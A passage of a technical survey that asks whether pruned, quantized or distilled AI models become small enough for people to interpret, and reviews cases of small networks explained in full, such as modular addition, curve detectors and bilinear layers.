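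The bias remains after this correction and is clearest in the distilled models. The Minitron with fewer layers scored 60.9% on MMLU, almost the same as the original, but its GSM8K score fell by more than half. This is surprising if, as Li's factual questions suggested, facts take up space in proportion to their number while procedures can be made shorter. One likely reason is that errors add up over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time solves 74% of ten-step problems, but one that gets each step right 87% of the time solves only 25%. MMLU questions also mostly test well-known facts, which a model has seen many times and probably stores more robustly than the obscure ones Li asked about.

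The calibration data also affects how well a pruned model performs. SparseGPT normally uses general web text, and when von Rad and colleagues used math and science problems instead, the pruned Llama's GSM8K score rose from 36.9% to 55%. Calibrating on web text had therefore removed weights that the model needed for math and kept others that it needed less, so the pruned model retained less reasoning ability than it had room for.

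The losses also vary widely between models. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 79% of its reasoning score after Wanda removed half its weights, twice the share Llama kept. But smaller models generally lose more. In Qwen models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, pruning left as little as 6–25% of the original GSM8K score, and quantization reduced the score by up to 30%. This makes it harder to reach a readable size by compressing a model repeatedly, because each round starts from a smaller model that tolerates compression less well.

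### A compressed model is a different model

Findings from inspecting a compressed model apply to the original only if compression preserves the relevant behavior. Von Rad and colleagues also tested safety (such as refusing harmful requests), fairness, privacy and other kinds of reliability. Across 17 combinations of model and method, they compared how much performance and how much reliability each compressed model had kept. The rank correlation between the two was −0.04 for safety, 0.33 for privacy and 0.36 for fairness, none of them statistically significant. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics tracked performance, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90.

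Seventeen cases are too few to rule out a moderate correlation for privacy or fairness. The individual results are more informative. GPTQ kept 99.9% of Llama's knowledge score but 84% of its safety score, and AWQ kept nearly as much of the knowledge score but only 68% of the fairness score. Wanda badly damaged Llama's arithmetic but left its safety score unchanged. Low-Rank Clone raised Qwen's fairness score by 24% and lowered its safety score by 28%. An inspector who found either the compressed model or the original safe would therefore still have to check the other.

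### Scaling laws for shrinking

If the damage from compression followed a predictable curve, one could estimate how far a model could be compressed without testing every case. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such curves in math, code and question answering. It measured the increase in cross-entropy loss on correct answers, which picks up changes too small to affect a test score.

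For magnitude pruning, the increase in math or code loss roughly follows

$$\Delta L = A\left(\frac{1-d}{0.3}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $d$ is the fraction of weights kept. The amplitude $A$ is the predicted damage from removing 30% of the weights, and depends on the model's size, its training data and its original loss. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how quickly the damage grows. In the models they used to develop the formula, losses rose steeply once pruning had removed more than a fifth of the weights. Wanda is gentler: in two models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, it changed the loss by at most 0.06 over the range they tested. Question answering followed no shared curve at all, and sometimes improved.

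Quantization degrades performance more abruptly. When each output channel had its own step size, losses were small at 4 bits and above but large at 3. Sharing a step size among fewer weights made the change less abrupt.

These rules are useful for choosing a compression setting, but they provide little information about models small enough for a person to read. Cheng and colleagues fitted the pruning formula to models that had kept 60–90% of their weights, and there is no evidence that it holds at 1% or 0.1%. Even within the normal range, the same compression setting changed loss by amounts that differed by a factor of a hundred across twelve public models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

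Their distillation experiments measured only how much it hurts to train a student repeatedly on the same examples. They further trained existing small models on about 200,000 tokens of a teacher's answers. After about twelve passes over the examples, loss on question answering had risen by 0.29 in the smallest student and 4.85 in the largest. An increase of 4.85 means the model typically gives the right token less than a hundredth of its former probability. With nine times as many different examples and the same amount of training, the loss fell by about 1 in every student. Small datasets can therefore make distillation look worse than it is.

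Busbridge and colleagues found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) that a student's loss can be predicted from its size, the amount of training and the quality of the teacher. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training, but only up to an amount of computation that grows with the student's size. A teacher thus helps a small model reach its best performance sooner, but doesn't seem to raise the limit set by its size.

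### Below one bit per weight

Models have been quantized to well below 4 bits per weight, but their predictions get worse. According to Ren and colleagues, 2-bit rounding with GPTQ multiplies the perplexity of Llama-3-8B by 6.4 and that of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters by 9.9. Their own format cuts perplexity by up to 70% compared with an earlier 2-bit method. Many methods described as 1-bit use 2 to 4 bits per weight, according to *All for 1-Bit* (2026), because they also store step sizes and exceptions.

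It may seem impossible to use less than one bit per weight, since even a plus or minus sign takes one. Chong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *NANOQUANT*, get around this by not storing the weights individually. They approximate each matrix as a product of two thinner ones that contain only 1 and −1, with a scale for every row and column:

$$W_{ij} \approx a_i\,b_j\sum_{k=1}^{r} U_{ik}V_{jk}.$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, setting $r$ to about 1,110 means storing 9.1 million signs in place of 16.8 million weights, or 0.55 bits per weight with the scales included. That is fewer values to store, but it doesn't help a reader, who would have to add up 1,110 products of signs to recover a single weight.

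Chong and colleagues shrank Llama-2-70B from 138 GB to 5.35 GB, a factor of 26, in 13 hours on one GPU. The compressed models still produce reasonable text but lose most of their ability on tests. At one bit per weight, Llama-3-8B's average on six commonsense benchmarks fell from 71.4% to 46.0%. Guessing would score about 37.5%, so the model kept a quarter of its margin over chance.

*ShamAN-Q* (Mei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved the same method by better accounting for which errors matter to the output. It lowered the perplexity of Qwen3-8B at about one bit per weight from 12.5 to 11.8. An uncompressed Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters is only slightly worse on the same text, with a perplexity of 12.7, and has about a thirteenth as many weights. The smaller model is therefore a better starting point for anyone who wants to read the parameters.

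Other recent results are much better. Gu, Li and colleagues compressed Llama-2-13B to 0.8 bits per weight and lost only 3.1% in accuracy (*BTC-LLM*, 2026). The most impressive example is a 1-bit version of Qwen3.6 27B from the company PrismML. According to PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026), it takes up 3.9 GB, down from 54 GB, and runs on a phone. PrismML's model card, *Bonsai 27B mlx 1bit*, reports that it keeps 89.5% of the original's average over 15 benchmarks.

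Bonsai is compressed very well, but it is no easier to read. In the 1-bit version, every weight is either −1 or 1 before scaling, so a reader can't save time by skipping weak connections. The company also offers a larger version whose weights can be −1, 0 or 1, and the zeros remove some connections. PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* gives the size of this version as about 27.3 billion weights in an unchanged architecture.

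Memory limits also favor models with more parameters. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) compared ways to use a fixed amount of memory and found that it is generally better to have more weights with fewer bits each. A model built this way can be small enough to fit on a phone and still have more parameters to read than a higher-precision model that takes up the same memory.

### What the smallest current models can do

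Instead of compressing a large model, one can train a small one from the start, and small models have become surprisingly capable. Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileLLM-R1*, trained a reasoning model with 950 million parameters that scored 15.5 on the AIME, a difficult high-school math competition. An older open model with about 50% more parameters scored 0.6. Liquid AI's LFM2.5-230M has 230 million parameters, 35 times fewer than Llama 3.1 8B, but follows instructions almost as well on one common test (kaitchup, 2026, *This Week in Open Models*). Pruning can't shrink a model nearly that much.

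Alibaba's MNN-Pocket-0.3B takes up 173 MB and averages 50 points on 11 benchmarks, compared with 44.3 for a Qwen model twice its size. Its developers advise against using it for complex math or large programming tasks, according to kv.by's *Alibaba представила компактную ИИ-модель MNN-Pocket-0.3B*. Small models do best on narrow jobs. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a half-billion-parameter model trained specifically to extract relationships between people, places and things from text came within 1.6 points of the best 3-billion-parameter model.

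Knowledge is harder to fit into a small model. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B beats a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model at using software tools, 71.4 points to 62.8, but trails it on graduate-level science questions, 63.4 to 80.4, according to ASCII.jp's *スマホで動くローカルAIが進化、ツール操作で大型モデル超えも Liquid AI「LFM3」発表*. This is consistent with Li's results.

Mixture-of-experts models can look smaller than they are because they use only some of their parameters for each token. *ZAYA1 8B* scores 89.1 on the 2026 AIME and uses only 0.7 billion parameters per token, but it has 8 billion in total.

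*Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) is the smallest model here, with 12 million parameters, and it runs the same layers several times to get more out of them. It scores 71% on a test that asks which of two sentences is grammatical, where guessing would give 50%, and 49% on a similar test of basic knowledge about the world. These scores are low partly because the competition it entered allows very little training text, so a model of this size could probably do better. Looking through its parameters at one per second would still take 141 days.

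### How far this is from a readable size

Post-training compression typically makes a model file two to ten times smaller. Extreme cases reach 26 times, or 31 times for *LittleBit*, a 2025 method that goes down to a nominal 0.1 bits per weight. Nearly all of this reduction comes from using fewer bits per weight. Ordinary quantization does not change the number of weights, while pruning and distillation reduced it by about half in Llama, with heavy losses in reasoning.

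At Gao and colleagues' pace of about nine weights per researcher-day, 100 researchers working 250 days a year for a decade would get through 2.25 million weights. To be that small, an 8-billion-parameter model would have to shrink by a factor of about 3,500, or be halved nearly twelve times. A trillion-parameter model would have to shrink by a factor of 440,000.

The estimate depends heavily on reading speed. If better tools made the researchers a hundred times faster, the 8-billion-parameter model would only have to shrink about 35-fold. Llama 3.1 8B is about 35 times larger than LFM2.5-230M, and the two are about equally good at following instructions. But LFM2.5-230M is a separate network with its own training, so reading it would explain how one small model follows instructions without explaining Llama's weights.

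## Controlled comparisons: is a pruned network easier to understand?

Engineers can prune half of a language model's weights, and a much larger share of an image classifier's, before the network stops being useful, but the remaining network isn't necessarily easier to understand. Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, describe three possibilities. Pruning might make the network easier to understand by removing superfluous weights that obscure a simpler function. It might make the network harder to understand by forcing it to pack its concepts more tightly. Or it might make no difference until the network starts to fail.

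### Early tests on image classifiers

Frankle and Bau pruned ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They removed 20% of the remaining weights at a time and retrained the network after each round. To measure interpretability, they compared the parts of images where a unit responds strongly with the parts that people had labeled with some color, texture, object or scene. They counted a unit as interpretable if the overlap was more than 5% of their combined area.

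Pruning barely changed the number of interpretable units until only 17% of the weights were left, after which the number fell along with accuracy. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. So a little over half of the labels written for the original network would have been correct for the pruned one. However, the 5% overlap threshold is lenient, and the test covers only what a unit responds to, not how the network uses it.

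Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked at the weights themselves. If a network consisted of separate modules, people could study each one alone. They divided the neurons into groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ and measured the normalized cut,

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)},$$

where each term is the share of a group's total connection strength that leads outside the group. A lower value means a more modular network. Because a sparse network is easier to divide whatever it has learned, they compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled.

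After pruning removed 90% of their weights, small MLPs that recognize handwritten digits were slightly more modular than all of their shuffled copies. When the neurons were divided into ten groups, an average group had 71% of its connection strength going to other groups, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), called such networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Small convolutional networks were no more modular than their shuffled copies after pruning. Filan and colleagues hoped that modular weights would make networks easier to interpret, but they did not test this.

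### A pruned vision transformer

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested this on DeiT-III, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights, mostly with a pruning method called Wanda, and then trained the pruned models to recover accuracy. Because further training changes a network even without pruning, Zhang also gave an unpruned copy the same training as a control.

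The weights did become more modular. Zhang divided the network into 12 groups and measured how far its normalized cut fell below that of shuffled copies. This gap rose from 0.27 in the original network to 0.54 at 70% pruning and 1.03 at 90%. At 90%, the average group sent about 9 percentage points less of its connection strength outside the group than in the shuffled copies (1.03 / 12). The gap stayed at 0.27 in the control, so the extra training didn't cause the increase.

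The more important test is whether the model's decisions became simpler. For a class such as American alligator, Zhang looked for a class circuit, a small set of nodes that can reproduce the model's decisions about which images show an alligator while every other node stays at its average activation. The model has 74,160 nodes, most of them single neurons or channels. The search gives each node $i$ an adjustable score $m_i$, keeps the node if the score is positive, and minimizes

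$$\mathcal L = \text{(disagreement with the model)} + \lambda\sum_i \sigma(m_i).$$

Here $\sigma$ maps each score into the range from 0 to 1, so the sum is a smooth count of the nodes kept, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for keeping each one.

Such a search can make one model look simpler than another for irrelevant reasons. If the search rewards correct labels, a circuit can learn to fix the model's mistakes. Zhang therefore rewarded agreement with the model's decisions, right or wrong. Transformers also rescale their activations at every layer, so when most nodes are off, the rescaling amplifies the rest, and a few nodes can have the effect of many. Zhang capped this amplification.

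A circuit can also be small simply because it reproduces the model poorly. Zhang therefore trimmed the circuits for each class until they all had the same fidelity, measured by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which circuit and model agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The average target was 0.69. If the model assigns half of the test images to the class, this corresponds to agreement on about 85% of them.

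At this fidelity, a class circuit in the original model contains 15.0% of the nodes, or about 11,000. Circuits in the four models pruned with Wanda are larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes. The table shows the models that Zhang retrained on labeled images.

| Measure | Original | Extra training only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 83.7 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 61.5 |
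| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Class circuit (% of all nodes) | 15.0 | +0.24 points | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Circuit's share of surviving weights (%) | 22.8 | not measured | 24.2 | 24.9 |
| How well neurons separate a class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy kept with 10% of nodes ablated (%) | 76 | 74 | 50 | 2 |

A few hundred extra nodes make little difference to someone inspecting 11,000. More importantly, removing 90% of the weights did not make the circuits smaller or more separate. Nodes shared by nearly all class circuits made up about the same fraction of a circuit at 70% pruning and a slightly larger fraction at 90%.

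### Why counting weights gives the opposite answer

The pruned circuits are simpler by weight count, with about a third as many weights as the original's at 70% pruning and a ninth as many at 90%. The reduction at 90% comes entirely from pruning the whole network, since circuits make up a slightly larger share of the remaining weights than they did in the original. The original's circuits contain 22.8% of its weights. At 90% pruning, circuits contain 24.9% of the remaining weights, or 2.5% of the original number.

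The lower count makes each neuron quicker to trace, but the circuit for one class in the 90%-pruned model still has about 2 million weights. At the rate assumed earlier of nine weights per researcher-day, 100 researchers would need most of a decade to read it.

Language models trained to be sparse from the start do have smaller circuits, with about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of comparable dense models. Zhang suggests that training can organize a computation around sparse connections, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation already organized in a dense network. This is plausible but untested, because nobody has trained the same vision transformer both ways, once sparse from the start and once dense with pruning afterward.

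### Do the circuits mean anything?

A circuit's size matters only if the model's accuracy on the class depends on that circuit. To check whether it does, Zhang pruned the original model to 70% in one step, without retraining, which reduced its accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%. Restoring deleted weights inside the alligator circuit brought accuracy back to 92%.

Across 100 classes, restoring the weights inside a class's own circuit, about 4% of the total, undid 93% of the damage from Wanda and 81% of the damage from magnitude pruning. Damage was measured by the probability the model gave to the right class. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits, or from random sets of nodes, undid at most 42%. The best of five standard methods for ranking weights by their importance to a class undid about 65%. The circuits therefore contain much of what the model needs to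 recognize each class, although Zhang tested only circuits from the unpruned model.

The absolute circuit sizes are much less certain. When Zhang doubled the penalty per node, the search found circuits in the original model that were just as faithful but had about half as many nodes. So 11,000 nodes is not the minimum, which is expected because the smallest circuit is hard to find. Two searches for the same class also returned noticeably different sets of nodes. The difference between pruned and unpruned models depends on the method. Without the cap on amplification, circuits in the pruned models were slightly smaller, but the difference was within the margin of error. None of the alternatives Zhang tried gave a statistically clear reduction in circuit size.

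One reason for caution is that pruned models are fragile. Ablating a random 10% of the nodes removes a quarter of the original model's accuracy, half of the 70%-pruned model's, and almost all of the 90%-pruned model's. A fragile model may need a larger circuit just to keep working under ablation. When Zhang replaced missing nodes with their activations on other images instead of averages, the circuits of a 90%-pruned model were no longer clearly larger than the original's, but those of a 70%-pruned model still were. Fragility also makes ablation less informative in general, because if removing almost any part breaks the model, the experimenter learns little about what each part does.

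The score for how well neurons separate a class fell from 0.853 in the original model to 0.791 in the 70%-pruned model. The extra training caused this drop, and pruning reversed a little of it, since the unpruned control scored 0.773. Without the control, the drop would have seemed to come from pruning. In an older model, DeiT-B, pruning lowered the score further. As in ResNet-50, pruning had no consistent effect on how readable single neurons were.

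### Features before and after pruning

Two studies from 2026 examined pruned language models with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of features. An autoencoder is expensive to train, so it would be convenient if one trained on the original model still worked on the pruned one. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, argue that this depends on how far pruning moves the activations. If pruning changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W$, its output on input $x$ moves by $\Delta W x$, and the quantity that matters is the average squared size of that movement:

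$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb E\,\lVert \Delta W x\rVert^2.$$

Magnitude pruning, which ignores $x$, moves the activations further than Wanda or SparseGPT.

Their experiments support this. They removed half the weights of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and applied autoencoders trained on the unpruned version. In the middle layers, where the damage was worst, magnitude pruning lowered a score for how well the reconstructed activations preserve the model's predictions only from 0.989 to 0.964. But researchers also use features to change a model's behavior, for example by switching off the features that make it guess someone's profession from their gender. Magnitude pruning lowered the score for removing such unwanted associations by 57%, and the score for changing one concept without disturbing others by 79%. Wanda lowered these scores by 21% and 28%.

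Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, are more optimistic about reusing autoencoders, because one trained on the original Gemma 3 1B still explained all but 2.4% of the variance in the activations after Wanda had removed half the model's weights. But the pruned model's perplexity had risen from 64 to 34,020, so it could no longer predict text. An autoencoder can evidently reconstruct a broken model's activations well, so good reconstruction is a poor test of whether an explanation still holds.

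Borobia and colleagues also trained new autoencoders on the pruned models and looked for matching features. Rare features were much more likely to have a match than common ones. When Wanda removed 30% of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, which did little harm to the model, 96% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 57% of the most common fifth. They conclude that pruning tends to destroy generic features and keep specialized ones.

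The match between the original and pruned models' features probably depends on both autoencoders having started from the same random numbers. Two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points matched much less, with at most 4% of their features in common. A feature that rarely activates gets few updates during training and stays near its starting point, so it could match whether or not pruning had preserved anything. This would also explain why switching off well-matched features changed the model's output no more than switching off poorly matched ones, with differences of at most 1.2%.

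### Can a compressed copy stand in for the original?

An explanation of a small, readable copy of a large model would describe the original only if the two worked the same way, including on inputs nobody had tried. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed. The researchers simplified the vectors that one attention layer uses to find it, keeping as few as four dimensions.

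On bracket patterns from the training data, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original needed for unfamiliar strings. A different simplification, which put all the attention on one position, slightly outperformed the original on deeper nesting. Someone inspecting a simplified model could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well the original handles new patterns, depending on the simplification.

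The same thing happened in a larger model trained to complete Java code. One attention head seemed to copy words from earlier in the program. With that head simplified, the model's predictions for repeated words matched the original's 75% of the time on Java but 61% on languages it hadn't seen. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a possible reason. In a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one, keeping only the two directions with the most variation preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept.

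These experiments simplified activations in small models, and pruning a large model's weights may have different effects. But Wanda and SparseGPT also depend on their calibration data, so they can remove a behavior that those data don't trigger. This is a serious weakness if the inspection is meant to find rare or hidden behavior.

A copy can often disagree with its original, even on ordinary images. In Zhang's results, the 70%-pruned models gave the same top answer as the original on 88–91% of images, close to the unpruned control's 90%. At 90% pruning, agreement fell to 65–67%.

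### Uneven damage

The disagreements fall unevenly across classes and images. For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet classifiers at each level of pruning to separate the effects of pruning from the randomness of training. Removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6%. But accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average, when chance alone would give about 50 such classes. The classifiers' most common answer changed for 10% of the test images, which tended to be difficult because they showed several objects or required fine distinctions. Rounding the weights to 8 bits affected only 119 classes.

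Zhang found that classes with larger circuits in the original model tended to lose more accuracy after pruning, with a rank correlation of about 0.4 at 90% pruning. So a pruned copy tends to be worse at representing the classes that take the most work to read.

Pruning can also increase errors more for some groups of people than for others, even when overall accuracy changes little. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) tested a classifier that recognized blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Pruning 95% of its weights lowered accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%. The rate at which it wrongly labeled men as blond rose by 50%, though only from 0.9% to about 1.4%, while the rate for women rose by 6%. Hooker and colleagues connect the larger increase for men to the training data, where blond men were 0.85% of the examples and blond women 14%. The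 pruned classifier also failed to recognize blond people more often, and this error increased more for women (from 19% to about 27%) than for men (from 63% to about 68%).

Compression does not always damage whatever is rare. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) compared 11 methods on language models and found that moderate compression preserved knowledge of famous and obscure subjects about equally well. Stronger compression caused uneven losses, but these did not always fall on obscure subjects. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that quantization slightly increased stereotyping, and did so similarly across demographic groups. According to *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), the effect of compression on bias remains an open question, although two direct comparisons found pruning riskier than quantization.

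Even quantization changes many individual answers. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a result by Dutta and colleagues in which 5–13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. In another study it cites, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the average bias score barely changed. An inspector who compared only the averages would miss these changes.

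### When inspecting the copy is enough

None of this is an objection to inspecting a compressed copy if that copy is the model people use. If a phone runs a pruned model, an account of that model only has to describe it accurately, even if the original would behave differently. The inspector needs the exact file the phone runs, because retraining or compressing it again produces a different model. The original's test results can't replace an inspection of the copy, because von Rad and colleagues found that a copy can keep its performance and still become less safe or fair.

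If people use the original network, a compressed copy can only suggest hypotheses about it. Someone who finds a mechanism in the copy can look for the same nodes in the original, ablate them there, and see whether the same behavior disappears. The closest copies are the least useful for this. An 8-bit copy usually behaves much like its original but has just as many weights to read. Zhang's 90%-pruned models have a tenth as many weights, but they give a different answer from the original on a third of the images.

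## Case studies: small networks that people have read in full

Nobody has compressed a large language model into something people can read, but researchers have read some networks that were small to begin with. These cases show what a complete explanation looks like, how much work it takes, and how easily an explanation that seems complete can have a gap.

### Addition by rotation

The best-known case is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters. It adds two numbers modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For 50 and 80, the answer is 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and then worked out how it computes the answer for all of them.

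The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ lies $ka/113$ of a full turn from the starting point. The network adds the angles of $a$ and $b$ and compares the total with the angle of every possible answer $c$. The score for each answer is approximately

$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{113},$$

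where $\alpha_k$ is the strength of frequency $k$. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

At frequency $k = 14$, the number 50 lies 22/113 of a turn around the circle, because $14 \times 50 = 700$ is 22 more than a multiple of 113. The number 80 lies at 103/113. Their sum is 125/113, or 12/113 after dropping the full turn, and the correct answer, 17, also lies at 12/113. But 25 lies at 11/113, so its cosine is 0.998, compared with 1 for 17, and this frequency barely separates the two answers. The network therefore uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 35, 17 and 25 are almost half a turn apart, and the cosine for 25 is −0.99. Adding all five cosines with equal strength gives 5 for 17 and 1.4 for 25.

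The network stores a position on the circle as a cosine and a sine, so it needs multiplication to add two angles:

$$\cos(x+y)=\cos x\cos y-\sin x\sin y.$$

For 50 and 80 at frequency 14, this is $0.341\times0.849-0.940\times(-0.528)=0.786$, the cosine of 12/113 of a turn. The attention heads and the MLP compute these products approximately.

### How they found the algorithm and tested it

None of this is visible in the raw weights. Nanda and colleagues noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. So they took the matrix that gives each number its starting vector and applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five.

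They then multiplied the last two weight matrices together to get a single map from neurons to answer scores. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced this map with an error under 0.55% of its size. Each wave corresponded to one direction in the MLP's activations, and the activations along that direction matched the cosine or sine of $w_k(a+b)$, which explained 93–98% of their variance. The researchers used the weights to find these directions, but they still needed activations to confirm what the MLP had computed.

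Ablation experiments supported this explanation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss substantially, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing. The explanation does leave out a small amount of noise in the real network's scores, which makes its predictions worse.

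Training itself had removed much of what would have made the network hard to read. The network first memorized its training pairs, and its accuracy on other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through the data before rising to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies through training and found that the rotation algorithm had formed gradually before the jump. Accuracy jumped only when weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks weights, removed the memorized answers. Someone reading the network earlier would have found the algorithm and the memorized answers mixed together in the same weights, as algorithms and facts are in a language model.

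### The part that nobody had read

The 2023 account described the MLP's inputs and outputs but did not explain how the neurons did the multiplication. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained this step for a slightly different network, which adds modulo 59 and gives both numbers fixed, equal attention. Equal attention averages two points on the circle. Their average lies in the direction of half the summed angle, so the MLP has to double that angle.

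Each neuron responds most strongly at its own angle, or phase, $\phi$, and writes to the answer scores with phase $2\phi$. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

(Here $k$ includes the factor $2\pi/59$.) Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve. In the network studied most closely, the rectangles' total area differed from the exact integral by 3–5%.

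This account predicted weak scores for some pairs of inputs, because the averaged point gets closer to the center of the circle as the two inputs get further apart. But the older formula, which has no such weakness, fit the actual scores better ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86). Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a smaller wave at twice each neuron's main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer just where the main wave fails. They also trained 151 networks from different random seeds. In 100 of them, every neuron read and wrote at the same main frequency, as the explanation requires, and 54 of those also had roughly evenly spaced phases.

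Modular addition is still a standard test case. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up using. *Assign and Add* (2026) examines a model trained on a broader arithmetic task and finds what appears to be the same modular addition circuit in the model's second layer. One neuron's activity in that layer almost perfectly matches a formula from earlier work on modular addition. If known circuits recur in larger models, researchers won't have to decipher those circuits from scratch.

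### Rebuilding a mechanism by hand

InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that respond to curved edges at particular orientations. *Curve Detectors* uses them as a test case because they are only slightly more complex than simple edge detectors, and because artificial curves are easy to generate. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), researchers worked out the algorithm from the weights, then built their own version by writing a small program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers without copying the originals.

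The handmade neurons responded to synthetic curves of various sizes and orientations much as the natural ones did, but they worked less well with colors and textures. Rebuilding neurons is a demanding test of understanding, since detectors based on a misunderstanding of an essential step probably won't work. But it reveals little about what else the original neurons do. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found additional curve detectors that nobody had seen by examining individual neurons. It also split some neurons with several meanings into simpler features. Researchers had therefore read only some of one of the most carefully studied parts of any network, and the curve detectors are only a small part of InceptionV1.

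### Removing the nonlinearity

An ordinary MLP is hard to read largely because of ReLU. Each neuron is on for some inputs and off for others, and every combination of active neurons gives the layer a different linear formula. A layer with 512 neurons could have up to $2^{512}$ combinations. Researchers can't tell from the weights which combinations matter, so they run the network on data to find out. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) notes that interpretability researchers long treated MLPs as irreducible for this reason.

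Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a layer without this switching. Each neuron in a bilinear layer takes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, giving $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$. This is a quadratic formula, and the same formula holds for every input. For any output of interest, such as the score for the digit 5, one can combine the neurons' formulas into a single symmetric matrix $Q$ and split it into eigenvectors $q_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

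$$x^{\top}Qx=\sum_i\lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2.$$

A person can read each term separately because the eigenvectors don't interact. Suppose a neuron has weights $w=(1,1)$ and $v=(1,-1)$. Both weighted sums mix the two inputs, but their product is $(x_1+x_2)(x_1-x_2)=x_1^2-x_2^2$. The eigenvectors, found from the weights without any data, are the two inputs, with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

In a classifier of handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top two eigenvectors for the digit 5, displayed as images, looked like its horizontal top stroke in different positions. In models trained without safeguards against overfitting, eigenvectors had large weights on stray pixels near the edge, and the researchers could see this flaw without testing the models on any images.

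Another test used a puzzle in which a network labels images by their similarity to a secret picture. Earlier solvers had needed the training images and a hint. In a bilinear version of the network, one eigenvector revealed the secret picture. The method doesn't work on the puzzle's original network, which isn't bilinear.

Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear language models reached the same loss as models with a standard MLP when trained for the same time, and a slightly worse loss when trained on the same amount of data. But their analysis of language models no longer worked without data, because they used sparse autoencoders to find meaningful inputs and outputs. This analysis found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not". The algebra also gets harder with depth, because stacking two bilinear layers produces fourth-degree terms, which have no equally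 simple eigenvectors. Attention adds another nonlinearity.

### From an explanation to a proof

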